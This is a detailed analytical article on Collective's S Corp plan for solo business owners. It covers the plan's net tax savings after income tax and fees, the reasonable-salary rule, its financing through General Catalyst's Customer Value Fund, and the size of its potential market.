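Collective sells its S Corp plan mainly on tax savings. Those savings come from the tax status, so an owner who elects it through a local accountant gets the same savings. An owner saves money overall only if the tax savings exceed the cost of the extra paperwork.

### Salary and profit

Employers and employees each pay 7.65% of wages in Social Security and Medicare tax. Self-employed people pay both halves, or 15.3%, as self-employment tax. The tax applies to 92.35% of profit, according to Terms.Law's *S-Corp Tax Savings Calculator* (2025). The other 7.65% is excluded because employees don't pay tax on their employer's half either.

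Social Security tax accounts for 12.4 percentage points of the 15.3% and applies only up to a yearly earnings limit, which is $184,500 for 2026, according to the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations*. Above that limit, only the 2.9% Medicare tax applies, plus another 0.9% on high earnings.

An S corporation owner pays the same 15.3% on her salary, half of it through the business and half out of her paycheck, but none on distributions.

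Say the designer now makes $150,000 a year in profit. Without S corporation status, she owes 15.3% of $138,525, or $21,194. If she elects that status and pays herself a $70,000 salary, payroll tax comes to $10,710. The difference is $10,484, the kind of saving that Collective advertises.

### The extra income tax

The election also raises her income tax, for two reasons.

Self-employed people can deduct half of their self-employment tax from their income, and an S corporation can deduct the employer's half of payroll tax. A smaller tax therefore means a smaller deduction, and the designer's deduction falls from $10,597 to $5,355.

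The second reason is a deduction for qualified business income, worth up to 20% of the profit from an unincorporated business or an S corporation. It was due to expire after 2025, but Congress made it permanent last year, according to ThinkAdvisor's *OBBB Permanently Extends, Enhances Section 199A QBI Deduction* (2025). An owner's salary doesn't count as business income, so the designer gets no deduction on the $70,000 she pays herself. The law, quoted in San José State University's *199A OBBB Changes*, also caps the deduction at 20% of her taxable income before the deduction is taken. Without the election, that cap makes her deduction somewhat smaller than 20% of her profit.

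The table uses the 2026 tax brackets and standard deduction from the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025). Its figures apply if she is single and has no other income.

| | Without the election | S corporation, $70,000 salary |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before her own pay | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Self-employment or payroll tax | $21,194 | $10,710 |
| Income after deducting half of that tax | $139,403 | $144,645 |
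| Standard deduction | $16,100 | $16,100 |
| Business income deduction | $24,661 | $14,929 |
| Taxable income | $98,642 | $113,616 |
| Income tax | $16,413 | $19,866 |
| Total federal tax | $37,608 | $30,576 |

Her taxable income rises by about $15,000, and part of the increase falls into the 24% bracket. She pays $3,453 more income tax, which offsets a third of the first saving and leaves her $7,032 better off.

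Other household income can change this. If she were married to someone earning $100,000, the cap on the deduction would no longer apply, so the election would take away more of the deduction and the extra income tax would be about $4,000. A well-paid job of her own can turn the saving into a loss. Once her wages from an employer reach the Social Security limit, she owes only Medicare tax on her freelance profit. An S corporation would still have to pay the employer's 6.2% Social Security tax on her salary, and she couldn't get it back. With $60,000 of freelance profit and a $40,000 salary from the S corporation, the election would cost her about $1,900 before any fees.

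Online calculators often leave out income tax. Gusto warns that its S Corp Tax-Savings Calculator excludes the business income deduction and state and city taxes. LawInc's *Tax Savings Calculator* shows a saving of $7,424 on $150,000 of profit with a $90,000 salary. With income tax included, a single owner would save about $3,300.

### What is left after the fee

A year of the S Corp plan costs $4,188, which would reduce the designer's $7,032 to $2,844. But the business can deduct the fee, which lowers her income tax by $804, so she keeps about $3,650. Each dollar deducted saves her only 19 cents in federal tax because the fee comes out of profit that isn't subject to payroll tax, and lower profit also reduces her business income deduction.

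That result assumes she would otherwise do her own books and tax returns for free. If she would have bought Collective's LLC plan anyway, the election adds only $1,800 a year to her fees, and she is about $5,300 better off. She would still have to subtract the price of a separate personal return.

Some of Collective's undated pages also offer the S Corp plan at $296 a month for customers who pay annually, which would lower the fee by $636.

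Owners with less profit gain much less. Collective's *The All-in-One Financial Solution for Self-Employed Entrepreneurs* gives the example of an owner with $100,000 of profit and a $60,000 salary. Collective says the election "could save you thousands of dollars every year". It saves her $4,950 in self-employment tax, but the saving after income tax is $2,582, which is less than Collective's fee.

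| Profit and salary | First saving | Extra income tax | Tax saving | Result after Collective's fee, if she would do her own books | Result if she would buy the LLC plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000, salary $40,000 | $2,358 | $687 | $1,671 | –$2,115 | –$277 |
| $100,000, salary $60,000 | $4,950 | $2,367 | $2,582 | –$869 | +$791 |
| $150,000, salary $70,000 | $10,484 | $3,453 | $7,032 | +$3,648 | +$5,308 |

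The last two columns include the tax deduction on the fees but not the cost of a personal tax return. With a $60,000 salary, an owner who does her own books breaks even at about $107,000 of profit. An owner who would otherwise buy the LLC plan breaks even at about $94,000, or somewhat more if she pays for a personal return.

Collective's *S Corps Made Easy* sets a lower income threshold. It is aimed at full-time owners "who make over $60,000/year", though an apparently older version of the page put the figure at $80,000. It also promises that membership "pays for itself within months". That is true for the designer at $150,000, whose tax saving covers the fee in about six months. At $60,000 or $100,000, a full year's tax saving doesn't cover the fee, so the plan is worth buying only if the owner values the bookkeeping and payroll enough to pay the difference.

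Accountants use similar rules of thumb. Thomson Reuters' *Tax Advantages of Single Member LLCs Making an S Corp Election* suggests a minimum of $50,000 in net income. At that level, an owner would need to spend very little on payroll and the business return to come out ahead. Formations' *S-Corp Tax Savings by Income* puts tax software at $300 to $500 a year, without payroll or bookkeeping, and a traditional accountant at $3,500 to more than $9,000. Formations competes with Collective and has a reason to make accountants look expensive, but if its range is roughly right, Collective's price is near the low end for having someone else do the work.

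### How low the salary can be

All these results depend on the salary. If the designer paid herself nothing and took the whole $150,000 as distributions, she would owe no payroll tax, but the reasonable salary rule prevents this.

Neither the tax code nor the regulations contain a formula for a reasonable salary. The IRS's *Wage Compensation for S Corporation Officers* (2008) lists factors that courts have considered, including the owner's training and experience, the hours she works and what comparable businesses pay for similar services. Terms.Law suggests 40–60% of profit as typical, and the accounting firm SDO CPA suggests 30–50% in its *S-Corp Tax Calculator for 2026*, but these percentages have no legal force.

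In its current guidance, the IRS looks at where the business's revenue comes from. Revenue from other employees' work, or from capital and equipment, can support distributions, but payments to the owner that come from her personal services should be wages. This test is awkward for a one-person business such as a freelance designer's, because she has no employees and little equipment, and her clients pay almost entirely for her own work.

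The best-known case concerns David Watson, an accountant in Iowa with nearly 20 years' experience. He was the only employee of his S corporation, which held his share in an accounting firm. In 2002 and 2003 it paid him a salary of $24,000 a year and about $200,000 a year in distributions. The IRS decided the salary was too low and charged the corporation more payroll tax.

At trial the government's expert, an IRS engineer named Igor Ostrovsky, estimated that Watson's work was worth $91,044. He started from surveys of accountants' pay, in which an experienced employee with no ownership stake earned about $70,000. He added a third because owners billed clients at rates about a third higher, then made a small deduction for untaxed benefits. Even a specialist's estimate of a reasonable salary can change substantially with new facts. Before he heard Watson's testimony, Ostrovsky had put the figure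 at $184,876 or more, at least twice his final estimate.

The trial court accepted the $91,044 and ordered Watson's corporation to pay $23,431 in tax, penalties and interest. On appeal, the corporation argued that no law set a minimum salary and that its intention to pay him $24,000 should decide the matter. Judge Beam (2012) rejected this argument for the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *David E. Watson, P.C. v. United States of America*, because courts look at what a payment is for, regardless of what the owner calls it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Bloomberg Law, *View From McDermott*, 2013).

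Even after the court raised Watson's salary, more than $100,000 a year remained free of payroll tax. But his accounting firm had other partners and staff who helped earn its revenue. Beam noted that Watson's pay was harder to determine than if he alone had produced the income, and cited a legal scholar's view that nearly all the income of a sole practitioner's service business may count as wages. The court didn't have to decide that question. If other courts adopted the view, most of Collective's customers would keep little of the saving.

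The published cases so far mostly involve owners who paid themselves very little or nothing. The Tax Adviser (2013) describes another, in which Glass Blocks Unlimited paid its sole owner $62,488 over two years and reported no salary, though he worked more than 40 hours a week. The IRS treated the whole amount as wages and charged $9,560 in payroll tax plus $3,605 in additions to tax, and the Tax Court agreed. A salary of $70,000 on $150,000 of profit is much easier to defend, but it isn't necessarily safe, especially if design studios pay people with her experience more.

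Each extra $10,000 of salary costs the designer about $1,860 in combined payroll and income tax. At a salary of about $90,000, the tax saving only just covers Collective's fee. At about $108,000, the saving disappears. She still receives about $34,000 in distributions, but the smaller business income deduction cancels what she saves in payroll tax.

If the IRS audited her and decided that a reasonable salary was $100,000 instead of $70,000, the business would owe another $4,590 in payroll tax for each year, plus interest and possibly penalties. Under Collective's terms, she bears that risk.

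### State taxes and Social Security

State rules can reduce the saving or add to it, and SDO CPA warns that state taxes, fees and elections have a significant effect. California, for instance, charges S corporations 1.5% of their profit, with a minimum of $800. The designer would pay about $1,120 on her $74,645 of profit after salary, while an LLC without the election would pay $800. New York City doesn't recognise S corporation status and taxes the business's profit at 8.85%, or about $6,600 in her case, though many unincorporated owners there pay a different city tax that they would no longer owe after the election.

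Many states let an S corporation pay the owner's state income tax on its profit and deduct the payment from its federal profit, which can increase the saving. An owner who takes the standard deduction gets no federal deduction for state income tax she pays herself. If the designer's state taxed her S corporation's profit at 5%, paying that tax through the business could lower her federal tax by about $700. A one-owner LLC that hasn't elected to be taxed as a corporation generally can't do this.

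As an employer, her business also has to pay unemployment tax, usually $42 a year to the federal government and often more to the state.

A lower salary also means a smaller Social Security pension, because distributions don't count as earnings. The earnings on the designer's record for the year drop from $138,525 to $70,000. She won't lose her eligibility, because $70,000 is enough to earn all four credits available in 2026. Each credit requires $1,890 of earnings, according to the Social Security Administration's notice in the Federal Register.

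Social Security bases the pension on a worker's 35 highest-earning years, adjusted for wage growth. If this year is one of them, the lower figure cuts her average monthly earnings by about $163. If her lifetime earnings are high, one year of the election reduces her pension by 15% of that amount, or about $24 a month. If they are middling, the share is 32%, or about $52 a month.

Over 20 years of retirement, $24 a month adds up to about $5,900 in today's money, not far below the $7,032 she saved in tax. But she gets the tax saving now and can invest it for decades, so it is probably worth more to her than the lost pension. An owner who spends the saving may be worse off later. The most the business can contribute to her retirement plan also depends on her salary, and falls from about $27,900 to $17,500.

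### Collective's savings figures

For years, Collective has advertised an average saving of $10,000. Different versions of its website give this figure for the 2020, 2021 and 2022 tax years. The current footnote, under Radfar's announcement about Open Ledger, says that savings estimates reflect members' average federal self-employment tax savings in 2023. Collective's price list gives a lower figure for the S Corp plan, with potential savings of "$8,000+/year".

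The footnote covers only self-employment tax, so its figure is comparable to the designer's $10,484 saving before the extra income tax and Collective's fee, not to the roughly $3,650 she keeps. To save $10,000 on this measure, an average member must earn much more than the $60,000 at which Collective starts looking for customers. She would need about $154,000 in profit if her salary were half of it, or about $125,000 if her salary were 40%. Only a minority of one-person businesses make that much.

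A few very profitable members could also pull up the average saving, and Collective doesn't publish the median or members' average salary. Without the salary figure, a high average saving could mean that members are prosperous or that they pay themselves too little. If their salaries are too low, the IRS could take back some of the saving.

In October 2026 Collective also said that its highest earners save up to $40,000 a year, Stanciuc reported. If this figure also counts only self-employment tax, a business would need very high profit to save that much. Once profit passes the Social Security limit, the only taxes left to avoid are Medicare tax and the additional 0.9% tax on high earners, which the University of Illinois Tax School says distributions also avoid. Each further $100,000 of profit therefore adds only about $3,500 to the saving.

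Under the 2026 rules, an owner with a $100,000 salary would need about $975,000 of profit to save $40,000, and one with a $184,500 salary would need about $1.34 million. Such businesses exist, and because Collective says "up to", its statement would be true if a single member saved that much. But the $100,000 salary would be about 10% of profit, close to the share that Watson paid himself in 2002.

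Collective could get to $40,000 with much less profit if it also counted income tax, because the business income deduction works differently for high earners. For a single filer with taxable income above $276,750, the deduction generally can't exceed half the wages the business pays, under the rules in Bradford Tax Institute's *IRC Section 199A*. A sole proprietor with no employees pays no wages, so she gets only the minimum deduction of $400. An S corporation pays her a salary, which counts as wages, so at this income level the election increases the deduction instead of reducing it.

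If the designer made $500,000 and took a salary of $140,000, she would save about $17,200 in self-employment tax and $21,700 in income tax, a total of nearly $39,000. A management consultant with the same profit and salary would save only about $14,600, because high earners in consulting and several other professions can't take the deduction. Collective hasn't said which taxes the $40,000 includes.

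The largest of Collective's figures, also reported by Stanciuc, is a total of about $350 million in taxes saved for members so far. At $10,000 per member per year, this equals 35,000 member-years, each being one member with the election for one year. Spread evenly over the six tax years from 2020 to 2025, that would be about 5,800 members a year, in line with the "thousands" Collective has mentioned. Growth makes an even spread unlikely. If membership had grown by 127% every year, the rate at which Collective says it is growing now, nearly 20,000 of the member-years would fall in 2025 alone. But Collective hasn't said whether that rate refers to members or revenue, or whether earlier years were similar.

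The $350 million total probably leaves out the same costs as the average. If income tax reduced it by a third, as it does for the designer at $150,000, about $233 million would remain. Fees of $299 to $349 a month over 35,000 member-years would come to between $126 million and $147 million. Members would then have kept roughly $90 million to $110 million, or about $2,500 to $3,100 a year each, and received the bookkeeping, payroll and business returns that the fees paid for.

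## How the $100 million is financed and repaid

Collective sold shares for $40 million of the $100 million in the headline of its October release. General Catalyst's Customer Value Fund is providing the other $60 million for marketing and expects to be repaid with a return.

### The $40 million Series B

Stanciuc reported that General Catalyst, QED Investors and Gradient Ventures led the Series B. QED specialises in financial technology, and Gradient is Google's AI fund. The investment bank FT Partners, the venture capital firm SemperVirens and Intuit Ventures also took part. Intuit Ventures' parent company competes with Collective through QuickBooks.

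These investors now own part of Collective and generally can't ask for their money back. They profit if another company buys Collective for a good price or if it lists on a stock exchange, and they can lose their whole investment if it fails. Investors in rounds like this usually buy preferred shares, which can let them recover their money before the founders and staff get anything if the company is later sold for a low price. Collective hasn't said whether its Series B works this way.

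Collective also hasn't disclosed its valuation, which determines how much of the company the $40 million bought. If investors valued it at $200 million including the new money, they got 20%, and at $400 million they got 10%. The only published valuation is $42 million for 2020, from Latka's *How Collective Hub CEO Hooman Radfar grew Collective Hub to $13M revenue*. That appears to be an estimate based on a February 2023 interview with Radfar. The interview's introduction mentions a $7 million seed round that sold 15–20% of the company, which implies a value of $35 million to $47 million.

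### How the Customer Value Fund works

A subscription company pays upfront to win a customer and earns the money back over months or years. Suppose Collective spends $1,200 on marketing for each new member on the S Corp plan and $200 a month to serve them (both figures are invented). It keeps $149 of the $349 monthly fee, so it needs about eight months to recover the $1,200. If it wants twice as many new members next month, it has to spend twice as much on marketing long before this month's members have covered their cost. It can therefore run short of cash even if every customer eventually becomes profitable.

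General Catalyst's *The Unbundling of "Growth" Equity* describes how the firm's fund fills that gap. The fund pays for marketing in advance. In return, it receives part of what the resulting customers pay, up to a fixed total. Once the fund has collected that total, the company keeps everything those customers pay.

If too many customers leave early, the fund may never reach its total. General Catalyst says it accepts that loss and gets paid only "if and when the company gets paid." A bank would normally expect its instalments even if customers left.

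The fund usually pays for only part of a company's monthly sales and marketing budget, up to 80% according to Axios' *General Catalyst offers startups a new alternative* (2024). By then General Catalyst had financed more than 40 companies this way, and it hadn't previously invested in most of them.

### The terms other companies got

Lemonade, an insurance company listed in New York, has published the most detailed terms. It said in 2023 that General Catalyst finances up to 80% of what Lemonade spends to win customers and receives up to 16% of those customers' premiums. The payments stop once General Catalyst has earned an annual return of 16% on the money it put in for that group of customers, according to Carrier Management (2023).

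Each group consists of everyone who joins Lemonade in a month when the fund pays for marketing, so the fund also collects from people who would have joined without seeing an advertisement. That seems broader than General Catalyst's description, in which the fund is entitled only to the value its spending created. If Collective's agreement is like Lemonade's, a designer who joined because a friend recommended the service would still help repay the fund.

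The arrangement looks cheap for Lemonade. It estimated that its marketing earned about 50% a year, so it could pay the fund 16% and keep the difference. The agreement originally provided up to $150 million over 18 months. Lemonade later announced an extension that added a year and $140 million and left the other main terms unchanged.

Grammarly, which makes an AI writing assistant, got a much larger sum, $1 billion, from General Catalyst in May 2025. Grammarly (2025) said the money was for sales, marketing and acquisitions but gave no repayment terms. General Catalyst received no shares, according to DealStreetAsia's *Grammarly bags $1b from General Catalyst to build AI productivity platform*. Its return is a percentage of the revenue from customers won with the money, up to a cap. Dataconomy's *Grammarly has just secured a $1 billion commitment from General Catalyst* (2025) adds that Grammarly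 will repay the capital. Neither outlet gives the percentage or the cap, or explains what Grammarly would owe if the marketing failed.

Grammarly probably buys companies with cash it saves because the fund covers marketing costs that Grammarly would otherwise have paid itself. The fund's model doesn't suit acquisitions directly, because it depends on tracing a group of new customers to a marketing campaign.

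The same reasoning probably applies to Otter.ai, whose software takes notes in meetings. Its money came from the Customer Value Fund nine days before Collective's announcement. *Otter.ai raises $320M from General Catalyst for enterprise growth* (Dina, 2026) lists product development among the uses of the money but gives no repayment terms. The $320 million is 3.2 times the $100 million in annual recurring revenue that Otter.ai passed in 2025 (*Otter.ai Caps Transformational 2025 with $100M ARR Milestone, Industry-first AI Meeting Agents*), while Grammarly's $1 billion was only about 1.4 times its annual revenue. Because these ratios differ so much, the $60 million is a poor guide to Collective's revenue.

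### An invented example for Collective

Collective hasn't disclosed its share of revenue, its cap or its churn (the share of customers who leave in a given period), so the numbers below are invented, except for the $349 monthly price.

Suppose the fund pays $1.2 million for marketing that brings in 1,000 members on the S Corp plan. It then takes 30% of their fees until it has collected $1.44 million, its $1.2 million plus 20%. The fund gets $104.70 of the designer's $349 monthly fee, and Collective keeps $244.30. In the first month, when all 1,000 members pay, the fund collects $104,700. After that, its monthly income shrinks as members leave.

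| Monthly churn | Members left after a year | What the fund collects | Fund's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 694 | $1.44 million, in the 18th month | +$240,000 |
| 5% | 540 | $1.44 million, in the 23rd month | +$240,000 |
| 8% | 368 | Never more than about $1.31 million | At most +$109,000 |
| 10% | 282 | Never more than about $1.05 million | At least –$153,000 |

At 3% monthly churn, Collective still has 578 of the members after 18 months and keeps their whole fee from then on. At 8%, the fund takes two and a half years just to recover its $1.2 million, and it loses money if churn stays above about 8.7%.

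Collective's real churn is probably well below that level, because an S corporation owner who leaves mid-year has to move her books and payroll elsewhere and find someone to prepare the business return. Some members will still leave because they close the business or take a job. Collective does not publish its churn rate.

At 3% churn, the 20% markup gives the fund a return of about 31% a year. The return is higher than the markup because the fund starts getting its money back in the first month, so on average it has much less than $1.2 million at stake. If the fund stopped collecting once it had earned 16% a year, as in Lemonade's agreement, it would collect about $1.32 million and finish in the 16th month. Under a fixed cap, a company whose customers stay pays the same amount sooner, so its annual cost rises.

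### Why a company would take this money

The main attraction is that the founders and earlier investors don't give up any more of the company. Suppose investors valued Collective at $260 million (again an invented figure) before the new money. Selling $40 million of shares would give the new investors 13.3% of the company, while selling $100 million at the same price would give them 27.8%.

The difference matters most if Collective does well. In that second case, investors would have received a sixth of the company for the extra $60 million, a stake worth about $167 million if Collective later sold for $1 billion. With the 20% markup from the example, the fund could collect at most $72 million on its $60 million. If Collective did badly, selling shares might cost it less, because shareholders in a failed company may get nothing, while the fund would already have collected part of the fees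 from Collective's customers.

General Catalyst argues that companies should save shareholders' money for spending with unpredictable results. A $10 million product team might produce nothing or something worth billions, whereas an established company can roughly predict what $10 million of marketing will bring in over two or three years. The argument serves General Catalyst, which sells this financing, but it is reasonable for a company that knows its churn and marketing costs well. It is weaker for a company entering a new market or selling to a different kind of customer, because past campaigns are a less reliable guide. Collective may be in that position with its cheaper LLC plan.

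The fund also shares the risk. In the example, if churn turned out to be 10%, the fund would absorb a loss of at least $153,000. If Collective had borrowed the $1.2 million from a bank, it would have had to cover that loss itself.

The fund therefore has good reason to check a company's numbers before it pays. Mirage (2026), an AI video company that took $75 million from the fund in March, said the fund backs companies with strong unit economics, meaning each customer brings in comfortably more than they cost. Pranav Singhvi, who co-leads the fund, said much the same about Collective. The fund presumably saw Collective's churn and marketing costs, so its decision to finance the company is some evidence that those figures are good.

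But General Catalyst isn't a neutral judge of Collective. It led the company's Series A in 2021, invested again in 2023 and co-led the Series B. The Customer Value Fund has separate investors, according to Dataconomy, so it shouldn't knowingly lose their money to help another part of the firm. Even so, marketing paid for by the fund could raise the value of General Catalyst's existing shares.

### What it can cost Collective

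The fund takes its share from revenue, before Collective pays its own costs. In the example, this leaves Collective $244.30 a month, or about $2,930 a year, for a member's bookkeeping, payroll, tax return and support until the fund is paid off. That easily covers an $80,000 bookkeeper shared among 50 members, at $1,600 each. If the bookkeeper serves only 25, the cost is $3,200 each, and Collective loses cash on every member during that period. The financing therefore depends on AI keeping staff time per member low.

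Such money can also make poor marketing look worthwhile. Suppose a $1.2 million campaign attracts 1,000 members who leave at a rate of 14% a month, and each still costs $200 a month to serve. Over time, they bring in about $1.06 million more than they cost to serve, so Collective would lose $136,000 if it paid for the campaign itself. With the fund paying, Collective makes $316,000 and the fund loses $452,000.

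Lemonade's 80% limit helps prevent this, because the company loses some of its own money on a bad campaign too. The fund could also refuse to finance more marketing after poor results, if its contract allows. Still, a company with $60 million that it can spend only on winning customers is under pressure to keep spending after it has reached the people who benefit most.

For Collective, those people are owners with high profits. If a larger marketing budget brings in more owners who make around $60,000, some will notice after their first tax return that the tax saving didn't cover the fee. If they then leave, Collective's churn would rise about a year after the marketing seemed to have worked.

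A company can also come to depend on the fund. If the fund withdrew, Collective would have to pay for new marketing itself while part of earlier customers' fees still went to the fund. Other providers of similar financing have run into trouble. Axios reported that Pipe stopped lending directly in 2023, and that Clearco, which had grown quickly with money from SoftBank, laid off staff and restructured its finances. General Catalyst is much larger and raised this fund's money separately, but companies that use the fund still rely on one source.

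### Why the two sums don't make $100 million of equity

In October, Collective raised $40 million in equity, which is money that investors pay for shares. Adding the fund's $60 million to that figure is common practice, and nothing in the release suggests that Collective hid the difference. But a reader who saw only the headline could easily assume that investors had bought $100 million of shares and that the company was worth several times that amount.

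Ladder, a strength-training app, used the same approach two years earlier. Its total was made up of a $15 million Series B and $90 million from General Catalyst's customer value programme, according to *Strength Training App Ladder Raises $100 Million* (2024) by Orrick, the law firm that advised the company. Mirage also counted its $75 million from the fund towards "total funding" of more than $175 million.

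Unlike money from the fund, a share sale also sets a new valuation for the company. According to Outlook Business' *Grammarly Secures $1 Billion in Non-Dilutive Capital from General Catalyst*, Grammarly could raise $1 billion without revising its 2021 valuation of $13 billion, though one investor thought the company was now worth much less. Collective's Series B did set a valuation, so not publishing it is the company's choice.

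Collective probably won't receive the $60 million all at once. Bipsiq's *Collective Raises $100 Million in Series B Funding and Growth Facility* (2026) calls it a "growth facility", a term for money a company can draw in stages. If Collective drew it evenly over 18 months, as Lemonade could with its first $150 million, the fund would pay for about $3.3 million of marketing a month.

Repayments from the first customers would begin long before that marketing ended. On the example's terms, with 3% churn, the gap between what the fund had paid out and what it had collected would peak at about $20 million in the 13th month. After that, Collective would pay the fund more each month than it received. Collective would get $60 million of marketing without ever using much more than $20 million of the fund's cash at one time.

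### Earlier rounds

| Announced | Round | Amount | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2021 | Seed and other early money | $8.65 million | Expa, QED Investors, Gradient Ventures |
| May 2021 | Series A | $20 million | General Catalyst, Sound Ventures |
| July 2023 | No letter given | $50 million | Innovius Capital, Gradient Ventures, The General Partnership, General Catalyst, QED Investors and others |
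| October 2026 | Series B | $40 million | General Catalyst, QED Investors, Gradient Ventures |
| October 2026 | Customer Value Fund (no shares) | $60 million | General Catalyst |

Collective said in 2021 that its $20 million Series A brought its total funding to $28.65 million, so the first amount, which it raised before that round, is $8.65 million.

The three earlier amounts add up to $78.65 million, but Collective (2023) gave a total of $82 million when it announced the $50 million. It didn't explain the $3.35 million difference. Some investors may have put in small sums between rounds, or Collective may have rounded the $50 million down.

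According to the Latka interview, Collective had already raised $25 million as an extension of its Series A by February 2023, five months before it announced its $50 million round. The interviewer called the $25 million a "note", which usually means a loan that later turns into shares. The $50 million probably included this money, because counting the two separately would bring Collective's total to nearly $104 million, far above the $82 million it reported. That would also help explain why Collective's next round, three years later, was only its Series B.

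Including the $82 million, Collective has now raised about $122 million from investors who own shares or probably will, plus up to $60 million from the fund.

### What 127% annual growth shows

Collective says it is growing by 127% a year, which means becoming 2.27 times as large. At that rate, a company with $1 million of revenue would reach $2.27 million in a year, and one with $30 million would reach about $68 million. Nobody outside the company can tell which is closer to Collective without the starting figure.

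Collective also has not said which period the 127% covers. If the figure refers to members, introducing a cheaper plan could have raised it faster than revenue. If it refers to revenue, it also includes the effect of price increases. If the main plan's price had risen from $299 to $349 a month entirely within the year in question, a 127% rise in revenue would have required only about 94% more members.

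Collective's earlier growth was faster in percentage terms, as is normal for a young company. In July 2023 it said its revenue had risen nearly tenfold since the Series A, which works out to a little under 190% a year.

Latka's figures suggest that growth slowed after that. It lists revenue of $6.7 million in February 2023 and $13 million in October 2024, an increase of about 49% a year. Latka mixes figures from companies with its own estimates, and its numbers for Collective seem inconsistent. It lists 2,000 customers in 2024, which works out to $6,500 in revenue per customer, but a year of the service cost less than $3,600 at the 2023 price.

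If the $13 million is nevertheless about right, a second year of 49% growth followed by a year of 127% growth would bring annual revenue to roughly $44 million. Two years of 127% growth would bring it to $67 million. Both figures fit the fund's usual customers, which had annual revenue of $30 million to $750 million in 2024, according to Axios. They are rough guesses based on a doubtful starting point, and Collective's revenue could be well outside that range.

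Collective's waitlist is an even less reliable measure. In 2023 the company said nearly 100,000 businesses were on it. If all of them had joined at $299 a month, they would have paid about $359 million a year, many times Latka's estimate for 2024. Joining a waitlist is usually free, and Collective evidently still needs a large marketing budget to find paying customers.

The growth rate also leaves out churn, and the fund's repayment depends on it. A company with 1,000 members needs 2,270 a year later to grow by 127%. If it loses 3% of its members a month, it has to sign up about 1,850 new ones during the year, which would cost about $2.2 million at $1,200 per new member. If it loses 8% a month, it has to sign up nearly 2,900, which would cost about $3.5 million.

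## How large the market is and who competes for it

Stanciuc said about 30 million American businesses have no employees. Probably only around a million of them earn enough for the tax saving to cover Collective's $349 plan. That is still far more customers than Collective is likely to have, so its main problems are finding those owners and keeping them from choosing something cheaper.

### From 30 million businesses to about one million

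The 30 million figure comes from tax returns. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Provides Resources, Data Tools, Website for Small Businesses* (2026) reports 30,427,808 "nonemployer" establishments for 2023, about 2% more than in 2022. Their revenue was nearly $1.8 trillion, an average of about $59,000 each. The bureau has since released data for 2024, as its *Nonemployer Statistics APIs* shows, but another year of 2% growth would hardly change the estimates below.

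To count as one of these businesses, a business needs only $1,000 in receipts a year, or even less in construction, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Nonemployer Statistics Methodology*. Somebody who sells $1,500 of pottery at weekend markets counts the same as a full-time consultant. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025) notes that the business may not be the owner's main source of income. In a survey by the payroll company Gusto, cited by Grubba (2026) in *Solopreneur Statistics 2026*, 41% of solo owners relied on the business as their primary income.

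Many of the newer businesses are also in a sector that doesn't suit Collective well. According to the Gig Economy Data Hub, the total rose from 24 million to 30 million between 2015 and 2023, and transportation and warehousing rose from 1.5 million to 4 million. That sector, which includes drivers for ride-hailing and delivery apps, accounts for about two-fifths of the growth. Few drivers make the profit of about $100,000 at which Collective's main plan starts to pay for itself.

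The U.S. Census Bureau publishes breakdowns of businesses by size of receipts, including one that covers Hispanic, minority and women owners in 2019. The table applies the shares for two of those groups to all 30.4 million businesses.

| Yearly receipts | Share in the lower-earning group | Businesses, if all were like this group | Share in the higher-earning group | Businesses, if all were like this group |
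|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 or more | 25.5% | 7.8 million | 32.4% | 9.9 million |
| $100,000 or more | 5.4% | 1.6 million | 8.2% | 2.5 million |
| More than $500,000 | 0.4% | 120,000 | 0.7% | 210,000 |

In both groups, more than two-thirds of businesses took in less than $25,000 in a year. An owner at that level would spend at least a sixth of her receipts on the S Corp plan and save almost no tax.

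Receipts are also larger than profit, because the U.S. Census Bureau (2025) counts them before expenses. By earlier calculations, the break-even point for an owner who does her own books is about $107,000 of profit. A designer who spends 20% of her receipts on software, travel and other costs reaches it with about $134,000 in receipts. An online reseller who spends 60% of receipts on stock and postage needs about $268,000.

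If the number of businesses falls at a steady rate as receipts rise from $100,000 to $500,000, then 1.0 million to 1.6 million businesses take in at least $134,000, and 330,000 to 550,000 of them take in at least $268,000. The number for which the plan pays for itself depends on how many are like the designer and how many are like the reseller.

These estimates could be too low, because prices have risen since 2019 and the two groups leave out non-Hispanic white men, whose businesses probably have higher receipts on average. But the estimates should also be lowered to account for businesses that are partnerships with several owners. Some others collect rent, which generally isn't subject to self-employment tax, so the election would save their owners nothing. Still others belong to people with well-paid jobs, for whom the election can lose money. One million is a reasonable middle guess,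 though half or twice that wouldn't be surprising.

The guess leaves out businesses that pay their owner a salary, because they no longer count as nonemployers. Many of Collective's own S Corp members are therefore among the 5.58 million firms that the Census Bureau lists with fewer than 500 employees, rather than the 30 million. Collective can also sell to similar owners who currently use an accountant. They already do the extra paperwork, so they would be comparing Collective's fee with the accountant's.

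A million members paying $4,188 a year would bring in $4.2 billion. If Collective's revenue is near the $44 million to $67 million estimated above from Latka's figures, it has the equivalent of 10,500 to 16,000 members at full price, or less than 2% of that million. If each new member cost $1,200 to win, as in the earlier invented example, $60 million of marketing would add 50,000 members, or about 5% of the million.

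Reaching the right people may cost more than that. An advertisement aimed at freelancers reaches mostly people who earn too little, and Collective can't see an owner's profit until she signs up or shares it. Collective can sell the others its $199-a-month LLC plan. The same method gives about 4 million to 5 million businesses that take in at least $50,000. But the LLC plan doesn't save those owners any tax, apart from the deduction for its fee, so they have to want the bookkeeping enough to pay $2,388 a year for it.

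### The forecast of large one-person companies

Stanciuc said Collective is also betting that AI will create many more large one-person companies, and cited data from Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses. In that data, the number of solo founders earning more than $1 million a year more than doubled between 2023 and 2025.

Solo founders earning more than $1 million still number only in the thousands, according to *Why Hire Employees?*, The Asia Business Daily's account of a Wall Street Journal report on Stripe's analysis. The number earning more than $10 million nearly tripled over the same two years. If there are 10,000 solo founders above $1 million and all of them joined Collective's S Corp plan, they would pay about $42 million a year. That would be a lot for Collective, but it's only 1% of the $4.2 billion above.

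A "solo founder" may have employees. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026), a separate analysis for Stripe, defines solo founders as people who launched a company without cofounders through Atlas, Stripe's service for setting up companies. In *The age of the solopreneur*, Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank (2026) acknowledge that Stripe can't tell solo businesses from employers when they sign up. Some of the founders above $1 million may therefore run small companies with employees.

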